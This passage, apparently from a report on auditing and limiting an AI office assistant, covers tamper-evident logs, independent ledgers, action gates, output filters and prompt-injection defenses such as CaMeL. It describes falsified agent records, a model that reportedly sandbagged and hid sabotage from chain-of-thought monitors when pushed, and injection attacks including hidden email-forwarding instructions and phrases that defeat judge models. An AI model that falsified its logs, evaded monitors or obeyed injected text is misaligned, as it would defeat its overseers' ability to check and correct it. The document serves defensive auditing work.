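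The chain protects only the fields used to calculate its fingerprints. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a log whose fingerprints cover the content and order of the entries but not their times. A rule that requires approval before payment depends on those times, so a reviewer should ask which fields the chain covers.

Anyone who controls the storage can also change entry 2 and recompute the 498 entries after it. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that its chain alone does not defend against this.

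A signature restricts who can rewrite the log. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Even at the top level, a provider that signs its own log can rewrite it and sign it again.

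A checkpoint is a copy of the latest fingerprint that an outsider keeps. If the firm sends h₅₀₀ to its auditor on Friday and someone rewrites entry 2 over the weekend, the log will produce a different h₅₀₀ on Monday. This one short value lets the auditor detect a change to any of the 500 entries without seeing the emails. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) similarly says that if a privileged user rewrites a whole log database, an auditor can detect it only if someone has stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

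*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain and mentions older methods, such as timestamping services and Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log of the certificates that identify websites. The firm could also simply email the fingerprint to its auditor. The interval between checkpoints matters more than the technology, because entries made since the last one can still be altered. With 2,500 emails and payments a month, a daily checkpoint leaves about 120 actions exposed and a weekly one about 600.

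None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every action. AuditWeave assumes honest recording, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design, states that completeness is not a goal. If the assistant emails a stranger but logs the lawyer's address, the chain will preserve the false address.

Numbering the entries helps a little. In *HANSARD* (2026), components outside the agent number everything that passes through the channels they observe, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. They cannot number actions that take another route. If the assistant's own software assigns the numbers, it can also omit an email without leaving a gap.

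### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that this weakness limits what an auditor can conclude. Suppose the firm claims that every external email in March had a valid approval, and the assistant's log lists two emails, both approved. Those may have been the only two, or the assistant may have sent another without approval and never logged it. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was an unlogged email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

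The proof rests on a model of who can do what:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- An approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.
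- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.
- A sound auditor never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted" in any history that fits these assumptions.

The condition on coverage follows from this model. Suppose the assistant could always have broken the rule once more without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then a sound auditor can never call the claim "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, an unlogged violation in the same month would have made it false and left the auditor with the same records. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that a violation would have changed.

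If an email never entered the log, the signatures, chains and checkpoints all still verify, because the omission changes neither the signed entries nor the outsider's copy of the fingerprint. An auditor therefore has to test completeness separately from integrity.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the gateway and the assistant's log both show that the assistant sent an email, and a complete record of approvals has no approval for it, then the claim that the assistant sends only approved emails is false, even if other records are missing.

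The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is optimistic. Without it, an entry in the assistant's log no longer proves that the action happened, so "contradicted" is harder to justify. Dropping the assumption doesn't make "supported" any easier to reach, because it only adds to the histories that fit the records.

Soundness is also a stricter standard than financial auditors use, since they work from samples and accept some risk of error. A reviewer who believes that omissions are rare may reasonably accept the assistant's log for routine emails. The approval should then state that the reviewer is trusting the provider's software.

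### Approvals that the assistant records itself

Suppose the firm requires a person to approve every email about its most sensitive clients. An employee clicks "yes" in the assistant's chat window, and the assistant logs the approval. An auditor cannot rule out that nobody clicked and the software wrote the same line anyway, so the argument about identical records applies to approvals too.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add an authorization condition, which requires independent evidence of the approval and of exactly what it covered. Under their example policy, a signed-in person approves a grant before the email is sent, and a separate authorization server issues and records it. The auditor can then compare the recipient and attachment hash in the grant with what the mail gateway delivered. If the assistant attached a different file after the approval, the hashes will differ. A log line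 that reads "approved" would not show the change.

The agent must not be able to alter the server. In Kodathala's design, the server runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent cannot rewrite the rules or forge a decision.

A March draft from the IETF (2026) requires users to delegate authority to an agent that acts for them, and requires audit trails to record whom the agent was acting for. A later version, which Zhao and colleagues quote, adds that confirmations during a run "do not by themselves constitute authorization". However, its minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met only this minimum could not show that the approval covered the address the email went to. Even a well-made grant of authority cannot show that the person opened the attachment before giving approval.

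### An experiment with falsified records

The software that runs an agent's model and carries out its tool calls, called a harness, usually writes the log too. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the source code of 16 frameworks for building or running agents, mostly coding agents. Models from two companies agreed that no framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. People rechecked some of the models' other judgements but not this one. Three frameworks kept an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other 13 kept no such log.

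The researchers then gave one coding agent, aider, a hash chain and made it falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim that every test had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as expected, because a hash chain protects whatever the software writes.

In a larger experiment, five harnesses each ran 14 programming tasks twice, with each run limited to seven minutes. The researchers copied 115 of the records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. Three language models and a human panel then judged whether each original and copy had been altered.

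They also tested comparing the harness's record with a ledger that the harness did not control. The ledger held all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. A program compared the two in both directions. Text only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and text only in the record had been invented or changed. They used new runs driven by two other companies' models for this test, so the ledger results below come from different records.

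| Who or what checked | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Ledger, runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 with only the exemptions named in advance) |
| Ledger, runs with GPT-5.5 and all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

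Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it missed half the alterations. Gemini caught more alterations but also flagged two in five clean records.

The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a task, and identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. A firm that asks a model to review its logs may therefore get a convincing explanation based on a false record.

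The zero in the last row refers to invented or changed text. The search for omissions found real gaps, not planted ones, in 15 of the same 84 records. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

False alarms depended heavily on a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. On the DeepSeek runs, the exemptions named in advance left 37 false alarms among 115 clean records. The researchers cut this to one by extending the list after reading those records, so a firm that connects a new log format should expect to tune the list. When the researchers later added two more harnesses without changing the rules, the comparison flagged none of the 56 clean records and caught 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those 52 counted as caught only after the researchers corrected how a script read one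 file format.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to insert text that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, while all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A repaired rule caught every attempt in a second round, but it flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

A ledger can accurately record a false statement. In another experiment, altered software reported to the model and in the record that a failing test had passed, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result. The separate record of processes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where this happened, because it showed that the test program had exited with an error. Similarly, the firm's mail gateway may hold a copy of an email that reads "we have paid your invoice". That copy proves that the assistant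 sent those words, but only the bank's records can show whether the firm paid.

The experiment covered short programming tasks with one operator, so its detection rates may not apply to an office assistant. The gap in SWE-agent's records is more relevant to the firm, because it arose in ordinary software without any attempt to deceive.

### What recorded reasoning is worth

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the firm logs this text, an auditor can use it to decide where to look. An auditor who reads "the address is not on file, but the user is in a hurry", for example, can go directly to the step where the problem occurred. But the text is the model's own account of its conduct, so a line that reads "I checked the recipient" does not show that the model checked.

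On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's "monitorability" had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour, here by reading the model's reasoning. The model card described the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage they had asked for.

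These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade detection. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. For the firm, a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol.

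Later models may offer even less of this evidence. OpenAI researchers and others called it "fragile" in a 2025 paper, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts expect other companies to extend an architecture used in Astra until people cannot read a model's reasoning steps at all. If they are right, a model update could make a requirement based on readable reasoning impossible to meet. The structural lines of the firm's scope do not have this problem, because reviewers can check an email's recipient against the list of domains without knowing what the model was thinking.

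### Where an independent record comes from

The firm probably already has several independent records. All its external email passes through a mail gateway, which can log the recipient and time and compute its own hash of the attachment. The bank or payment processor records the account, amount and date of each payment. An authorization server, if the firm has one, records approvals. The company that hosts the model may keep a copy of each call. The firm still needs the assistant's own log for details that these records lack, such as the client folder.

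Someone then has to match the records in both directions. For payments, a script can check whether each of the month's 500 log entries appears on the bank statement, and whether each of the assistant's payments on the statement appears in the log. A payment missing from the log shows that the log is incomplete. An entry with no matching payment may be false, or the payment may have failed. The assistant needs its own login, because otherwise a payment missing from the log could be an employee's.

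Each record covers only its own channel. A gateway that logs every email doesn't record a document the assistant shared by link or uploaded to a website, so the firm has to block those routes or log them separately. Keeping a second record also creates a second store of personal data. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields the decision rule needs, and limiting who can access them and for how long they are kept.

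The comparison loses its value if one person can edit both records. An administrator who runs the assistant's log and the mail gateway could delete the lease email from both, and the records would still agree. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out, an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires everyone to trust the operator. An action can also go missing from both records by accident, if the provider's software writes both from one internal message and that message gets lost.

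Dai and colleagues had a related weakness in their early runs because the harness and the ledger shared a database login. The harness could have added false rows to the ledger, although it did not. For the runs with all rules fixed in advance, they used separate logins and blocked every network route except the one the ledger recorded.

Zhao and colleagues treat a gateway run by another team as independent. That is reasonable if the worry is a faulty assistant or a project team covering up a mistake, but much less so if the firm's directors want an email deleted. Reviewers can cite existing security controls. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes AC-5, on separating duties, and AU-9, on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

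A record held by another company gives better protection against the firm itself. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the model's provider returned its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A firm that plans to rely on such copies should test whether it can retrieve them and ask how long the provider keeps them.

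For payments, the bank is already another company. Email needs more care because the firm's own administrators may be able to delete gateway logs. The firm could have the gateway send each delivery record to an outside archive immediately, which leaves less time for tampering than a daily checkpoint. In the lease case, the stranger also has a copy of the email that nobody at the firm can edit, but the firm found out about it only because the client complained.

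## Rules that software around the model can enforce exactly

Logs and independent records help an auditor find a forbidden payment after the firm has made it, but an action gate can stop the payment beforehand. The gate can enforce some rules without error even when the model is unreliable.

### How an action gate works

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for €250. The model writes a payment request with an account number, an amount and an invoice number. The assistant's software sends the request to the gate instead of the bank, and waits. The gate looks for the account on the payee list and adds the €250 to the firm's other payments to that account today, including pending ones. If those payments already come to €300, the total would be €550, so the gate blocks the request and alerts the duty manager. An invoice for €200 would bring the total to exactly €500,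 and the gate would send the request to the bank. Some gates can also escalate an action, which means holding it until a person approves or rejects it.

The gate makes the same comparison whether the model misread the invoice, invented it or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in it.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate enforces a rule exactly if it blocks every action that would break the rule and allows every other action, so that its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. A gate that blocks everything has no misses, but it also blocks all permitted work.

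In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a mechanism that watches a program and can only stop it is limited to enforcing "safety properties". A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in the sequence of actions and nothing later can undo it. "Never pay an unlisted account" qualifies, because the violation happens when the payment goes out.

Two preprints from 2026 apply this idea to AI. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an example much like the firm's assistant, which sends emails and transfers money. Ray's first theorem is that a gate can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the facts available to it, whether the next action would break the rule.

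One half of the proof constructs the gate, which records past actions and blocks only those next actions that would break the rule. The system starts in compliance and the gate blocks every step out of it, so the system stays compliant however often the model retries. The other half covers rules that are not safety properties. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule even though, after each step, the sequence could still have gone on to comply. A gate that never blocks compliant behaviour has to allow each step, so it allows the violation.

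"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a rule of this kind. If the assistant pays a supplier on Monday and nobody has confirmed the payment by Friday, the rule has not been broken, because the confirmation may still come, and the same is true on every later day. The gate cannot recall the money, and blocking the payment on Monday might have stopped one that someone would have confirmed on Tuesday. Adding a deadline does not solve the problem, since a gate cannot make anyone confirm on time. The firm could instead adopt a rule that a gate can enforce, such as requiring confirmation before each payment or forbidding new payments while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for more than two days.

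The gate can't enforce other rules exactly because it lacks the necessary information. The rule "Pay only invoices that the firm owes" is broken at a definite moment, but nothing in a payment request shows whether the supplier did the work.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a similar theorem. An exact gate, which they call a monitor, exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence of actions is forbidden. They distinguish violations that are specified actions, such as a payment to an unlisted account, from violations that consist of delivering a forbidden text. A gate can enforce a rule against the first kind exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one. For the second kind, it must also determine whether the text is forbidden. The firm's gate can therefore enforce the list of permitted email domains exactly,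 but intercepting every email is not enough to identify confidential attachments.

Ray also gives a reason to keep the rules simple. If a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always work out whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can do this for a narrower language that still covers spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access". A reviewer can ask the provider to run this check, which would reveal a cap that never takes effect because of a drafting mistake.

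### What the payment cap guarantees

The one-page scope lists 40 payees and caps payments to each at €500 a day, so the assistant can pay out at most €20,000 a day. If a gate enforces the list and the cap, this limit holds even when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

The firm's total loss also depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. Suppose a manager reviews the payments at six every evening. The cap resets at midnight, so the assistant could pay €20,000 after Monday's review and another €20,000 on Tuesday before the next one. The firm could therefore lose up to €40,000 between reviews. With a weekly review it could lose up to €160,000, because the seven days between reviews touch eight calendar days. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would prevent the doubling at midnight.

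If the firm also limits the daily total, it can set that limit below €20,000. It makes about 24 payments each working day, so even if every payment were for €500, the total would average about €12,000 a day. A daily cap of €15,000 would probably affect few ordinary days.

Enforcing these limits exactly reduces the damage that errors can do, but it does not make the assistant's work correct. If the firm owes an electrician €480 and the assistant pays the office cleaner instead, the gate allows the payment because the cleaner's account is on the approved list and the amount is under the cap. An assistant that pays nobody also stays within every limit while the firm's bills go overdue.

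The firm can catch more of these errors by giving the gate more records to check. Many accounts departments use three-way matching, in which they pay an invoice only if it agrees with a purchase order and a record of delivery. The gate can make the same comparison, which would catch the payment to the cleaner. It would still allow payment for goods that never arrived if an employee recorded the delivery by mistake.

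### Runtime assurance in aviation and control engineering

Engineers have long used a related method, runtime assurance, to control aircraft and machinery. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module reads the sensors and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

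The switch has to happen early enough for the simple controller to stop the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the distance every tenth of a second, the vehicle can travel another 2 metres between checks. The module therefore has to switch at least 42 metres from an obstacle, or slightly farther away if the complex controller can accelerate between checks. If the distance readings are right and the brakes work, the vehicle will then stop in time whatever the complex controller does.

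ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this arrangement for aircraft that contain complex functions. A safety monitor checks the complex function, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when necessary. Developers can then focus verification on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are much simpler.

An office assistant rarely needs a second controller because, unlike an aircraft, it can usually stop. But stopping mid-task can cause problems. If the assistant tells a supplier that the money is on its way and the gate then blocks the payment, the firm has sent a false statement. Ray's theorem does not cover such effects because it assumes that a blocked action has no outside consequences. A reviewer should ask what happens to half-finished tasks.

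### CaMeL and hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward all its user's emails to a third party. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which prevents such text from determining an agent's actions.

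Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a signed lease to the client's lawyer, whose address is in a letter in the client's folder. CaMeL gives the request to a planning model that is given a list of the available tools but none of the documents. The planner writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the address, attaches the lease and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the firm's policies before each tool call. If the letter also says "send the whole folder to this address", the instruction has no effect, because the planner never receives it and the program has no step that sends the folder.

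A forged letter could still give a fraudster's address as the lawyer's. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions but not the data that passes through it. To stop the forged address, the firm needs a policy, such as requiring any address taken from a document to match the one in the client's file.

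Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. They reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints figures from an earlier paper that show one successful attack in 963 attempts with the model o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gemini completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

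According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two attacks were recorded as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a scoring error that treated quoting a hotel review as obeying it. In the other, the user had asked for a payment that a document specified. The firm faces the same problem whenever an employee says "pay this invoice", because the invoice is supposed to determine the account and the amount. CaMeL cannot check whether an invoice is genuine, so the firm still needs the payee list and the cap.

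Later tests by developers of competing designs found a much higher cost in unfinished work:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
- *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was secure but did not produce a usable result. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks.

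These developers used their own models and setups, so their results do not refute the original ones. But they show why a reviewer should ask for the share of tasks completed as well as the share of attacks blocked, since an agent that does nothing can block every attack without completing any tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but the researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the database text in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email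 to its plan.

The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that stops data from entering the instructions. They tested it with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. On another benchmark, protecting each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that attacks designed to adapt to it might.

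Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. They also showed that a fake cookie notice could lead an agent to click an advertisement without departing from its plan. A gate can check the recipient of a "send email" command, but the coordinates of a click do not show whether it will delete a file or log in to a bank. A firm that wants exact limits should therefore give its assistant specific tools instead of control of a screen.

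### What a perfect score on 48 attacks shows

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. The gate extracts the text from each proposed tool call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and then applies the operator's own rules. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers compiled themselves, and it raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Models usually take at least a second to respond, so the delay is not a serious objection to gates.

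The 48 attacks used known techniques, in largely the same categories that Aegis's patterns cover, so the result shows that the gate catches the kinds of attack it was built for. The attacks were not a random sample of what the firm will face, so the test does not support any estimate of the miss rate in use. With a random sample, the rule of three would have put that rate below about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Because the code is public, an attacker can also study the patterns and write an attack that matches none of them.

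Aegis can exactly enforce the rule "block any call that contains this pattern", but attacks that don't contain the pattern can still get through. The payee list does not have this gap, because the list itself defines which accounts are permitted.

The false-alarm rate may not apply to the firm either. At 1.2%, the firm's 2,500 monthly emails and payments would produce 30 false alarms. But all six false alarms in the test were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack, and the firm's assistant writes no database queries.

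*Parallax* (2026) reports that, in another curated test, its gate blocked 277 of 280 attacks with no false alarms on 50 harmless cases. The three it missed were ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, that the software had classified as acceptable. With the strictest settings, the gate blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the harmless cases.

### What a reviewer has to verify

The €20,000 limit depends on four conditions, which a reviewer can test on the firm's own system.

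**Every action passes through the gate.** Aegis, for example, cannot stop a payment that an agent makes outside the software Aegis has modified. The firm can give the bank login only to the gate and block the assistant's other outbound connections. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the reasoning behind network controls is that most actions with outside effects need an outbound request. Isolation is not enough by itself, because sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of recipients (*Before the Tool Call*, 2026). The reviewer should try to reach the bank from the assistant's machine without going through the gate.

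**The gate's facts are trustworthy.** If the gate takes the date from the model's payment request, the model can avoid the cap by putting tomorrow's date on a payment. Ray's version of the cap therefore requires a trusted clock. The running totals also have to include payments in progress. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could each read a total of €300 for a supplier, each allow another €200, and bring the total to €700. The reviewer can test this by submitting two €200 payments at the same moment.

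**A gate failure blocks the action.** *AgentTrust* (2026) includes 13 tests to confirm that its gate fails safely when its components break. The reviewer can switch off the firm's gate, submit an ordinary €50 payment and check that it does not go through. Payments should also be blocked if the payee list is unavailable or nobody responds to an escalated payment. The firm will need a manual way to pay urgent bills during an outage, and the assistant must not have access to it.

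**The model cannot change the gate.** If the assistant's login can edit the payee list, instructions hidden in an invoice could lead it to add a fraudster's account. The reviewer should log in as the assistant and try to change the list, the cap and the gate's software. The reviewer should repeat these tests after each update to the assistant's tools. For example, if the payee list is a spreadsheet in a shared folder, an update that lets the assistant save files there would also let it change the list.

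## Rules that software around the model can enforce only with errors

The firm's gate can hold emails sent to addresses outside the client's file because it can check each address against a list. It cannot use a list to determine whether an email discloses something its recipient has no right to see. Suppose the assistant drafts an email telling the other side's lawyer that the client would accept €200,000. The email is routine if the client approved that offer, but a serious breach if €200,000 is the client's private minimum.

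The firm needs an output filter to enforce a rule like this. Usually a second language model reads the draft and scores how likely it is to break the rule, and software holds the draft if the score reaches a threshold. The filter can make errors because it lacks a fact, such as whether the client approved the offer, because nobody decided exactly what counts as confidential, or because the model misreads the text. The firm can supply more records and write a clearer rule, but the model will still misread some drafts.

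### The theorem about perfect filters

For some rules, no filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved that, for a model that can produce every possible finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the correct answer on whether the rule forbids it.

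An algorithm that decides the rule can serve as the filter, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, someone with a perfect filter can find out whether the rule forbids a certain text by trying prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces that text, then checking whether the filter blocks it. This procedure always finishes, so it is an algorithm that decides the rule. If no such algorithm exists, there is no perfect filter, and every filter gives the wrong answer on infinitely many texts.

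Software can correctly decide every case under a ban on listed phrases, but no software can do so under a ban on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would take a harmful action when run.

The theorem does not apply to outputs of bounded length. If the assistant's emails can have at most 10,000 characters, there are finitely many possible emails, and a gigantic table listing the right answer for each would be a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues show that no general method can build such tables from the length limit alone, but this does not prove that a particular table cannot be built.

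The theorem also does not set a minimum average error. Suppose a finite set of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a system writes in practice. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set blocks every forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a filter exists for every rule, although perhaps nobody knows how to write it.

The theorem therefore does not excuse a filter that misses half the violations in ordinary use, though a buyer can cite it against a provider that promises perfect enforcement of every possible rule. The firm's filter makes mistakes for more ordinary reasons, and the firm has to measure how many it makes.

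### One filter and 2,000 emails

The assistant gets 2% of the firm's 2,000 monthly emails wrong, which makes 40 bad emails and 1,960 good ones. If there is no address check and a filter with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reads all of them, it catches 36 of the bad emails and lets 4 through. It also holds 98 good ones, so only 36 of its 134 alerts (27%) are real.

If the firm tolerates one bad email per 1,000, it can accept two a month. This filter misses more than that, and would need a miss rate of 5% or less to meet the limit.

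The 98 held emails take time to release, and the delay can also do harm. One of them might warn a client that an option on a lease expires that afternoon. Amer and colleagues argue against treating blocking as a harmless error, because a filter can withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs.

### Trading misses for false alarms

The firm can catch more bad emails by lowering the filter's threshold, but the filter will then hold more good ones. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of good and bad emails both follow bell curves with the same spread, this filter could work at any of these settings:

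| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Bad emails sent per month | Good emails held per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4 | 98 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 196 |
| 1% | 27% | 0.4 | about 540 |

For any fixed set of information about an email, there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to show that no filter, combination of filters or other wrapper that uses the same information can go below that rate. A real filter may well do worse, so a provider can improve a poor one by combining it with others that read the same draft, but once the combination reaches that limit, only new information helps.

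Ray also tested whether models use information about an instruction's source. He made two identically worded versions of each of 123 tool calls. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a document or tool with no authority to give it. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than guess. When told the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the rest equally. The firm could similarly show its filter the record of offers the client has approved, if the filter's model is good enough to use it.

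### What Ray measured with 23 judges

Ray had 23 language models score 97 ordinary user requests and the goals of 35 planted attacks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. He measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen request, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The results ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. He could not show that any model was better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that scored 81%, but with only 35 attacks the test could easily have missed a real difference.

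When Ray set Gemma's threshold to keep misses below 10%, Gemma missed about 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The judges received the instructions without any history, so a filter with access to the client's folder might do better.

He then added one short fixed phrase to each attack, without changing what the attack asked for, and kept the same threshold. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way, with Gemma's rising from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive. Anyone who can get a letter into a client's folder could try such phrases on the firm's filter.

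A filter also changes what an agent does next. In 949 simulated tasks with planted attacks, Ray's stricter filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. When he reran 389 of the tasks, five attacks succeeded only with the filter on, because the blocked agent did something else instead. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from complete tasks with the filter running, as well as the filter's scores on a fixed set of texts.

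### Adding a second filter

Suppose the firm adds a second filter with the same error rates and holds an email if either filter objects. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the second catches 90% of the bad emails the first missed, and 0.4 a month get through. If the second misses exactly the same emails as the first, 4 a month still get through, the same number as with one filter.

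Engineers have long known not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers made equivalent mistakes on them.

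Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Models from different developers still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

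That correlation gives a rough idea of what a second filter might achieve. If two filters each miss a share p of violations and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, that is about 6%. The same formula gives the false alarms:

| Filters | Bad emails sent per month | Good emails held per month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 98 |
| Two, independent errors | 0.4 | 191 |
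| Two, error correlation 0.56 | 2.4 | 139 |
| Two, identical errors | 4 | 98 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the firm would narrowly miss its tolerance of two. This is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues measured preferences between responses, and their correlation does not separate misses from false alarms. The firm can measure the overlap on its own emails by running both filters on the same confirmed violations and counting how many get past both.

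### Voting and repeated sampling

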